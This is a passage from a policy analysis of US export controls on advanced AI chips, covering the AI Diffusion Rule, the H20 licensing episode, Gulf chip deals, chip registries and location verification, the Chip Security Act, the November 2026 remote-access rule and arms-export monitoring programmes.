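BIS explained that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries with no licence requirement. A worldwide requirement would let officials see where all chips were going and step in when an order looked suspicious. The agency argued that its caps would affect only developers near the frontier, because it set the allowances for national operators about 12 months behind the number of chips it expected the most advanced models to need. People in the middle group could still use American AI models over the internet. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "build a trusted technology ecosystem", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

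The rule's drafters also thought it answered the complaint about uncertainty, because it set out the allowances for three years in advance. That is a fair reply to critics who want predictability above all. In January 2025, a company in Warsaw would have known how many chips Poland could import by the end of 2027, and could have planned around the number even though it would have disliked it.

Some support for the rule came from industry. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called the rule essential for competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them and competes with Chinese developers, so it had less to lose from the caps than Nvidia did.

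Chip makers and their trade groups attacked the rule at once. In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), SIA president John Neuffer complained that the government had rushed it out without meaningful industry input and was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". A month earlier, the CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, had joined four other groups in a letter warning about the rule. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret".

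The SIA expanded on its objections in April, in another filing also called *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025). It called BIS's promise that the rule would leave most AI technology alone "simply incorrect", because the licence requirement and quotas covered a vast range of mainstream computing products regardless of what buyers did with them. It also feared that such complicated rules would hurt American chip makers abroad for years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

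BIS and the SIA may both have been right, because the rule would have restricted few buyers but much of the trade. Most buyers could have stayed under the limit of 1,700 H100s, an order worth tens of millions of dollars and far more than a hospital or a university department needs. But a few cloud companies buy most of the chips, and they would have faced the caps or the approval process.

Finkle's claim that the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs is only narrowly true. Some gaming cards are powerful enough to fall in the controlled category, but in the same rule BIS widened an existing exception so that sellers could ship chips not meant for data centres without a licence to anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

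The warning about lost markets is harder to judge. Fortune put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at over 80% when the rule came out, so a buyer who reached a cap in 2025 would have had few other suppliers. A cap that lasted for years could still have given foreign rivals time and customers. Since nobody ever had to comply with the caps, there is no evidence either way.

### Never enforced

In an April 2025 letter published by Rep. McCormick's office (2025), a group of members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw or restructure the rule and offered to help write something more targeted. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS's new leadership announced that the agency would repeal the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them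 as second-tier partners.

Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule until the agency formally withdrew it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American export law, which made the main Chinese alternative less attractive to the buyers the industry was afraid of losing.

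The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, while companies relied on an official's promise not to apply it. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips, and noted that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. The same document added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to be used for diversion. A lawyers' summary in Legal 500 nicknamed the result "AI Diffusion" 2.0.

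The new regime is much narrower than the one it replaced, but it is stricter for some small buyers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS deleted the small-order exception along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. A Brazilian university that wants eight H100s now needs a licence, while under the Diffusion Rule it could have bought up to 1,700 a year without one. By the critics' reasoning, deleting the exception was a mistake, because an order of eight chips can do little harm but still has to wait for a licence.

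President Trump still sides with the industry in principle. On the day of the announcement, he said the controls applied only to the most advanced chips and that selling the others was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### The H20

The clearest case of an unpredictable licensing decision involved the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule so that it would need no licence. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the weaker category of controlled data-centre chips begins. That category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 3.2, but the H20's was about 2.9.

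On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company directly, and it published no proposal and allowed no period for comment. The government said it acted because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly for stock and supplies it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s.

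Within four months, Nvidia's H20 chip went from needing no licence to being in effect banned, and then to being available for a fee. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August it began to receive them. Officials expected 15% of the revenue in return, although no regulation provided for this. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

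People who want tighter controls see the April decision as overdue. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which helps when a model answers users' questions. TPP doesn't measure this, so Nvidia could follow the rule and still sell China a very useful chip. BIS also had a reason to act in secret, since Chinese companies would have stockpiled H20s if it had proposed the change and taken comments for two months.

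That defence works for April but not for July, because if the chip was dangerous enough to justify a sudden ban, taking a share of the revenue did not make it safer. The episode supports the claim that unpredictable licensing is costly. It provides little evidence about the effects of broad licensing, since the requirement covered a narrow class of chips and mainly affected the country that American officials worry about most.

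### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia got their chips through negotiation. Both were in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule, and they needed licences even without it. In May 2025, days after BIS dropped the rule, Trump visited the region and announced an AI partnership with the Emirates, including a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports gave a preliminary figure of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the Emirates at about 50,000 H100s in total through the end of 2027, not counting chips for approved operators.

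The Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The first licences came only in October, after Emirati officials had made firm plans to match the value of the chips with investment in the United States, Bloomberg reported. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions. The Saudi approval came during a visit to Washington by the crown prince, who raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

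For an exporter, this uncertainty differs from that of a slow review. Nvidia could have supplied perfect paperwork on every Emirati customer and still had to wait for a deal between two governments. The investment condition is also unrelated to whether a buyer will divert chips. It favours rich buyers, while a harmless company in a country with nothing to offer Washington gets no benefit.

The agreements do have some security benefit. A government that wants more chips next year has a reason to police the ones it has, and the Diffusion Rule relied on the same incentive when it offered to double the caps of countries that gave assurances. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters can ship chips to the Emirates without a licence if the United States has approved every company in the transaction in advance. That gives exporters a much clearer answer than they had in 2025.

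### Faster routes and who else would use them

Critics of broad licensing would generally keep some controls but make them narrower and faster. They favour exceptions for allied countries, a presumption of approval for other low-risk buyers, and binding deadlines for the government. These changes would speed up legitimate sales, but smugglers could try to exploit each of them.

An exemption for allies works well as long as risky buyers don't shift their orders to allied countries. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 orders in the earlier example come from allies, including only 1 of the 10 risky ones. If officials exempt the allies, they review 400 orders, 9 of them risky, and hold up about 43 harmless orders for each risky one instead of 99. But if 4 of those 9 smugglers set up companies in allied countries, officials still hold up 391 harmless orders and can catch only 5 smugglers, while the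 other 5 buy freely.

Opponents of exceptions would cite Megaspeed, which American authorities suspect of diverting chips and which denies doing so. Chip exports to Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and Malaysia, where it uses data centres, needed no destination licence before November 2026. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia, but it might not have prevented the suspected diversion, because the investigation was already under way in 2024, before BIS published the rule.

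Small-order exceptions can be abused in a similar way. Under the Diffusion Rule, a smuggler with ten front companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year if each company had certified that it was an independent buyer. The limit applied to the parent company, but to enforce it BIS would have had to discover that the ten had the same owner.

Under a presumption of approval, companies must still apply for a license, but a newly registered front company has no record that would give officials grounds to refuse. Nvidia described the risk of diversion as low in its applications for China, even in those that named possible installers whose offices reporters later found empty. With a presumption of approval, an application like that, with no obvious problems on paper, would succeed unless someone visited the offices.

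Binding deadlines address the most common complaint, which is the wait. The stricter proposal would count silence from BIS after 90 days as approval, as in effect already happens after 25 days under the exception for weaker chips.

Visits to buyers, which pause the clock on licence decisions, make a strict deadline difficult. If the clock kept running and licences were approved by default at the deadline, a government that wanted its companies to have the chips could refuse the visit and wait. Officials who expected this would probably refuse the licence just before the deadline, so exporters would get quicker answers but more refusals. It would be safer to count only the time officials spend on the file, not the time they spend waiting for a foreign government, but that would not help applicants whose cases are stuck abroad.

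## The case for monitoring chips and customers after the sale

Some supporters of chip controls would let most sales go ahead and then monitor where the chips go and who uses them. A front company can produce convincing paperwork when it orders chips, but it then has to house them, power them and find users for them. This creates evidence that no licence application could contain, and officials could gather it without making harmless buyers wait.

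Researchers who work on chip tracking make the most direct case for monitoring after the sale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, hopes that tracking will reduce the need for licences and bans covering whole countries, as Brass and Aarne wrote in its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In Congress, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsor the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported AI chips are. The bill would add this requirement to the existing licences, so exporters would have to accept tracking without getting the faster sales that the researchers have in mind.

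Nvidia and the SIA, the main critics of tracking, doubted that it would work at scale and feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips.

The proposals rely on a chip registry, technical checks of chips' locations, and know-your-customer rules for data centres. The table shows which measures existed in early December 2026 and which were only proposals.

| Tool | Already in use | Proposed |
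|---|---|---|
| Registry | Export filings, and monthly reports on some sales, without serial numbers | A central record of every advanced chip |
| Location verification | Nvidia's own tool, which it is making compulsory for some overseas cloud companies | A legal requirement under the Chip Security Act |
| Customer checks | Conditions on H200 licences for China, and the November 2026 rule on data centres | Independent audits, and clearer legal authority under the Remote Access Security Act |

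### A registry by serial number

A chip registry would be a database with an entry for each accelerator. Brass and Aarne suggest that the entry could hold the chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the country or site where it runs. A registry could work in four steps:

1. The chip maker enters each chip before selling it.
2. Every later seller reports who bought the chip and where it is going.
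3. The data centre confirms that the chip has arrived, and reports any later move or sale.
4. Officials or auditors pick serial numbers and ask the owners to show that they still have those chips.

Recording chips at the factory would be fairly easy because few factories make them. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Tracking resales would be harder. An Nvidia chip may pass through a server builder, one of a few big distributors and then one of many small resellers, and its record is out of date as soon as one of them fails to report a sale.

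Officials would therefore need to test the entries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips. An honest owner would lose the use of a few chips for a while, but an owner who had secretly sold them could not comply. Checking labels is less reliable. Prosecutors allege, for example, that smugglers with ties to the server maker Super Micro put serial-number stickers on dummy servers for inspectors to find.

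No registry records how many AI chips each buyer currently has. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many it has now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Approved data-centre operators had to keep such logs and report twice a year until BIS abolished their programme in November.

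### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

A registry records where a chip ought to be, and location verification checks whether it is there. Satellite positioning is the obvious method, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. It is also easy to fool, and Brass and Aarne estimate that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200.

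Most researchers prefer to time a message. A "landmark" server, which officials trust and whose position they know, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

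maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

Dividing by 2 allows for the journey there and back. Each millisecond of reply time therefore adds 100 km to the greatest possible distance.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald used the example of a chip sold to Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds, so officials can be sure the chip isn't in China without knowing which building it is in.

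Officials learn much less from a slow reply. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in southern China or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a message but can't send it faster than light, so a delay only makes the chip look further away. Officials could put the burden of proof on the owner by clearing any chip that gives one fast reply and looking more closely at the rest.

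The estimate is less accurate than the formula suggests because cables rarely run straight, networks hold messages in queues, and the time the chip spends signing its reply also counts as distance. Brass and Aarne put the error at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. Taipei is harder because it is only about 180 km from the mainland coast, so a server there would need a reply in less than 1.8 milliseconds to rule the mainland out.

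Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie within the distance limit from each one, but it is difficult to work out a precise position from these limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which officials use past measurements from each server to find the most likely location. This estimate is more precise than the simple distance limits but easier to cheat, because it assumes that messages travel at their usual speed. A smuggler could lease an uncongested private fibre line to make a distant chip look nearer.

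The key must also stay secret, because someone who copied it out of a chip could use another machine next to the landmark server to reply in the chip's place. Brass and Aarne concede that a moderately or highly skilled adversary could defeat the timing method. But they think a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for nearly everyone except governments, since a smuggler would need a convincing false reply for every missing chip.

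Brass and Aarne estimated that a system using software on existing chips and a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has the security hardware that the method needs, and engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The estimate covers only the technical system, and the people who would follow up suspicious results would probably cost much more.

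Timing checks work only when a chip is running and can reach the network. They reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and nothing about data centres deliberately kept offline, which inspectors would have to visit. A smuggled chip might never reply, and officials would notice only if they knew that the chip existed and should be replying. Location verification therefore also depends on a reasonably complete registry.

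### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and its requirements have changed since. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have let exporters use regular site audits, certificates from American companies that kept control of their own chips, timed messages, or other methods approved by the Commerce Secretary. An August text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have given Commerce a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) begins with a government assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion.

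The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then included a version in its defence bill, and in December negotiators cleared it and the AI Overwatch Act for the final package with minimal changes, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December, so the bill did not yet require anyone to verify a chip's location.

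The SIA told Congress in March that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, had said in private that they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

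Nvidia's own products are now strong evidence that tracking chips is workable. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips and that can report which country the chips are in. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, and would check customers' sites after delivery. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which shows that location reporting works for customers who cooperate. Nvidia has published much less about how the tool would cope with an owner trying to deceive it, and at launch the company would not say whether the tool would help against smuggling.

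Nvidia also disputes the need for a law. In October 2026 it described the known diversion of controlled American products as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. If so, tracking every exported chip would burden many buyers for a small benefit. Supporters point to criminal cases, including one in March in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Dorsey (2026) complained in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the United States has "no idea where they go". That weakens Nvidia's argument, because known cases are a poor guide to total diversion when nobody tracks the chips.

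The security objection is harder to dismiss. Any feature that responds to outside messages gives hackers one more thing to attack, and foreign buyers may suspect it does more than its makers admit. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The SIA warned against rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could reduce trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

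*The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name, says the text does not require anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A timed message reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but nothing about the customer's data or models. Brass and Aarne add that owners would prove their own claims about their chips, which is less intrusive than letting a government watch them at will.

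A foreign buyer might still doubt that the requirements would stop at tracking. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Blocking a chip that fails this check would be close to what Nvidia means by a kill switch. The ban in the current bill limits only what that bill requires, so Foster's plan gives critics a good reason to treat tracking as a first step towards stricter controls.

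### The November 2026 rule

Location verification doesn't show who uses a chip over a network. Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud company. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, gives these examples and reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

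According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around limits on shipments. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the agency's stated concerns as faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and changes in the military balance.

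A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. It takes 759 H100s or H200s to exceed that threshold, or 95 servers of eight chips each. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds, so 334 are enough. Tencent's 15,000 would total about 45 times the threshold.

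As with direct sales, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. So does a Chinese company that rents through an intermediary. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a licence may also be needed when an otherwise permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply AI models for a company from a D:5 country.

**Linked data centres.** An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. An operator that rents Chinese customers 400 H200s in Johor and another 400 in Bangkok exceeds the threshold only if the two sites are linked. The law firm suggests that operators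 consider separating the computing power for these customers from the rest.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of several unrelated operators. This would be an awkward way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each user's question can go to a different site. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder training models more than running them.

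The supplier must ask whether companies or people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers, and must keep records of the answers. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, and the supplier does not resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, so avoiding the question does not help the supplier.

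Avellar and Grunewald describe how such checks could work. A supplier could search company filings for hidden owners and compare a customer's stated plans with its known business. Independent auditors could then review whether the checks were adequate. These methods are better at catching careless customers than determined ones, who can rent through anonymous shell companies, hide their location with a virtual private network, and split their work among providers.

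**Notices to buyers.** Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that it will need permission before giving restricted companies that much computing power. The warning is necessary because the duty continues after the sale and falls on whoever holds the chips, even if someone else imported them. For example, a data centre in Osaka that bought its H200s for Japanese customers needs a licence if it later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, because BIS counts that change of use as a transfer within the country. Foreign companies also cannot rely on the usual allowance for products with a small share of American parts, according to the National Law Review (2026).

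Data centres that were already giving restricted companies significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, and because BIS's own 90-day clock can pause, an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. Legal 500 lists as open questions what would happen to such an operator and which factors BIS will weigh in its case-by-case review of these applications.

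Separately from the data-centre rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. BIS also reviews these applications case by case, and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions.

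Buyers in the five countries are exempt from this destination licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. For these sales, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption doesn't apply to the data-centre rule, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if its Chinese customers push it over the threshold. The table assumes that restricted companies rent less than half of each data centre's computing power.

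| Data centre | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Licence because of the customers? | Licence because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No | No, with monthly reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 H200s | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 700 H200s | No | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 15,000 B200s | Yes | No |
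| American-owned, in Texas | 15,000 B200s | No | No |

A data centre can go over the threshold without a licence if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter files details with BIS. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next, and BIS excludes any that generate new content. The exception spares large online shopping and social media companies from needing a licence for ordinary business, but it depends entirely on how the chips are used. The same chips could train a language model the following week. A registry or a timed message would not show the change, and only the data centre could detect it, by monitoring the customer's work.

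### Whether BIS may license a computing service

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, and a chip rented remotely stays where it is. BIS long advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. In 2009 it wrote that a cloud company was not the exporter when a customer exported data produced on the company's computers. In 2014 it reached a similar conclusion about software that customers use online without downloading, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user.

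Many in Congress assumed that only a new law could change this. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another place, if the Commerce Secretary decides it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. Sen. Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely to train AI models. BIS had also supported the bill, which makes its later claim that it already had the power look weaker.

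BIS can reply that it is licensing the chips, not the service. It already refuses chips to buyers who would put them to military use, and on this view it can also object to their use in a data centre that serves Chinese companies. Tan similarly argued, months before the rule, that BIS could restrict cloud computing at foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the chips they import. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its controls on shipments.

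This reply works well for new exports, because BIS has a shipment to license and the data centre's operator knows the terms before buying. It is weaker for chips already abroad. If an operator takes on a Chinese customer, BIS calls this a transfer, even though no chip moves or changes owner. The reply is weakest for operators that had Chinese customers before November, since even the use of their chips stays the same. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition these operators' licences would lift, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

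Cloud companies may obey BIS even if it hasn't won that argument, because they need new chips regularly and nobody disputes that BIS can refuse to license them. Challenging the rule in court would also be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal rule.

Congress may settle much of the dispute. The White House added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia also now supports legislation that would give the November rule explicit authority. The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the rule, because it could also cover data centres inside the United States. At present, a Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor could look for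 some in Texas, although Tan suspects most would rather not, since American agencies can watch them more easily there.

### What monitoring can replace

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules by themselves. Suppose that 500 H200s in Kuala Lumpur stop responding to the landmark server. Officials write to the owner, who blames a network fault. Weeks later, an inspector finds empty racks. By then the government has lost the leverage it had before the sale, and even with a perfect system for detecting diversion, it would only have learned of the loss sooner.

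The threat of detection can still prevent diversion when the buyer has something to lose, such as access to next year's chips, but a front company that intends to place one order and disappear has almost nothing to lose. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for advance review when the buyer is established and expects to buy again, but a poor one for unknown new companies. Monitoring also suits small orders. The Brazilian university that now needs a licence for eight H100s could agree to regular location checks instead, and the harm would be small if it broke the agreement.

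Rented chips differ from sold ones because the operator can cut off a customer within minutes. If a data centre discovers that a customer is a front for a Chinese military company, it can stop any further use, although the customer keeps anything already downloaded, including models it has trained. Monitoring can therefore replace more of the advance review for rentals than for sales, if the operator wants to detect such customers. Tan adds that letting some rentals continue may help American agencies learn about Chinese AI companies by watching what they do on American cloud services, which the agencies could no longer do if those companies left.

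These tools do little to limit China's total computing power. An H200 that BIS has licensed for Shanghai would pass a location check, appear correctly in the registry and have an approved owner, but it would still add to China's capacity.

Monitoring also needs staff. A server can time thousands of replies a day, but a person has to find out why a chip stopped replying. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap in its resources. They propose that exporters and private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet, and an auditor paid by the exporter would have the same reason to be lenient as the laboratories that test H200s.

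So far the government has mostly added monitoring to licensing instead of replacing licensing with it. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for its chips, and its supplier must also ask about the cloud company's customers. The November rule replaces licences with reports for American-owned buyers in the five countries and for recommender systems. In both cases BIS relies on what companies tell it and doesn't require a technical check of where the chips are or what they are used for.

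## The case for controlling only military items and military uses

Licensing and monitoring both target the chip, but some critics of the chip rules would base controls on the buyer and the purpose instead. They would license weapons and the parts designed for them, refuse sales to hostile armed forces, and leave general-purpose accelerators to the market. The United States already controls arms in roughly this way, so the approach has been tried.

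The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supports barring sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military. But its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It argues that chip makers need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips.

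James A. Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling arms and dual-use goods, made a similar argument during the Biden administration. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he defended the ban on arms sales to China but concluded that "the best policy is to export chips to China, but not their production technology." RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) recommends keeping controls on "specific military end-uses, and AI systems with direct battlefield relevance" and dropping blanket commercial bans.

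All three would restrict the machines that make advanced chips, which are civilian factory equipment, as well as military goods. ITIF explains that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But they all think companies should be free to sell the chips themselves to civilian buyers, even in China.

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that the controls covered a few critical technologies when they began in 2022 and now cover much of the semiconductor industry. A rule tied to military buyers might be harder to expand in that way.

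### How the United States controls arms exports

The State Department licenses commercial arms exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR's Munitions List covers weapons and many of the parts specially designed for them. A processor specially designed for a missile is an arms item, but an off-the-shelf H200 is not, even if a missile maker buys it. The Commerce Department licenses some less sensitive military parts.

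Makers, exporters and brokers of items on the Munitions List must register with the State Department every year and pay a fee. An exporter applies for a licence for one end user and attaches a purchase order. For more sensitive equipment, the foreign buyer also signs a certificate promising not to resell or re-export it without American approval. The State Department must notify Congress of large sales. Mast modelled the AI Overwatch Act on this procedure.

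The US government also sells weapons directly to other governments. The buyer signs an agreement that limits how it may use the weapons, forbids it to pass them on without permission, and requires it to keep them secure. If the buyer substantially breaks these terms, US law bars further sales until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't recur.

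Arms export controls cover a narrow range of goods, but almost every export of a listed item needs approval, whoever the buyer is. Officials therefore have a file on each of those sales before anything goes wrong. People who want to free general-purpose chips from controls would copy the narrow list, but officials would then lose their files on chip sales.

### What arms inspectors find

The State Department checks commercial arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme. The department's *End-use monitoring* regulation makes every export under the ITAR subject to these checks, but officials select only a few hundred cases a year, partly by comparing applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names. They may check a buyer before issuing a licence, between licence and shipment, or after delivery.

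| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavourable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 (30%) |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 (36%) |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

The 2022 figures come from the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, and the later ones from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

An unfavourable inspection rarely means that inspectors found weapons in the wrong hands. In fiscal 2022 they documented no diversion but did find three unauthorised re-exports or transfers. In fiscal 2025 the most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, a factor in 55 of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm the order or the delivery, and in 9 they couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed.

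The percentages are also a poor guide to buyers in general, because officials pick the cases that look suspicious. In Europe the unfavourable rate fell from 41% in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary for 2024 to 22% a year later, and much of that drop could come from a change in which cases officials picked. Still, Blue Lantern shows that officials who visit or question arms buyers regularly find problems that the paperwork concealed.

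The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Its embassy staff must carry out at least one routine check each quarter. For the most sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night vision devices, they inspect the storage site every year and compare serial numbers with the record. One inspector said he always looked at the seals on missile containers and checked the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

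When these checks turn up a possible violation, the State Department has to investigate it. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations, with 105 listed as closed and 53 as open. The State Department had told Congress of three violations since 2019 and couldn't show that it had decided whether most of the others met the criteria for reporting.

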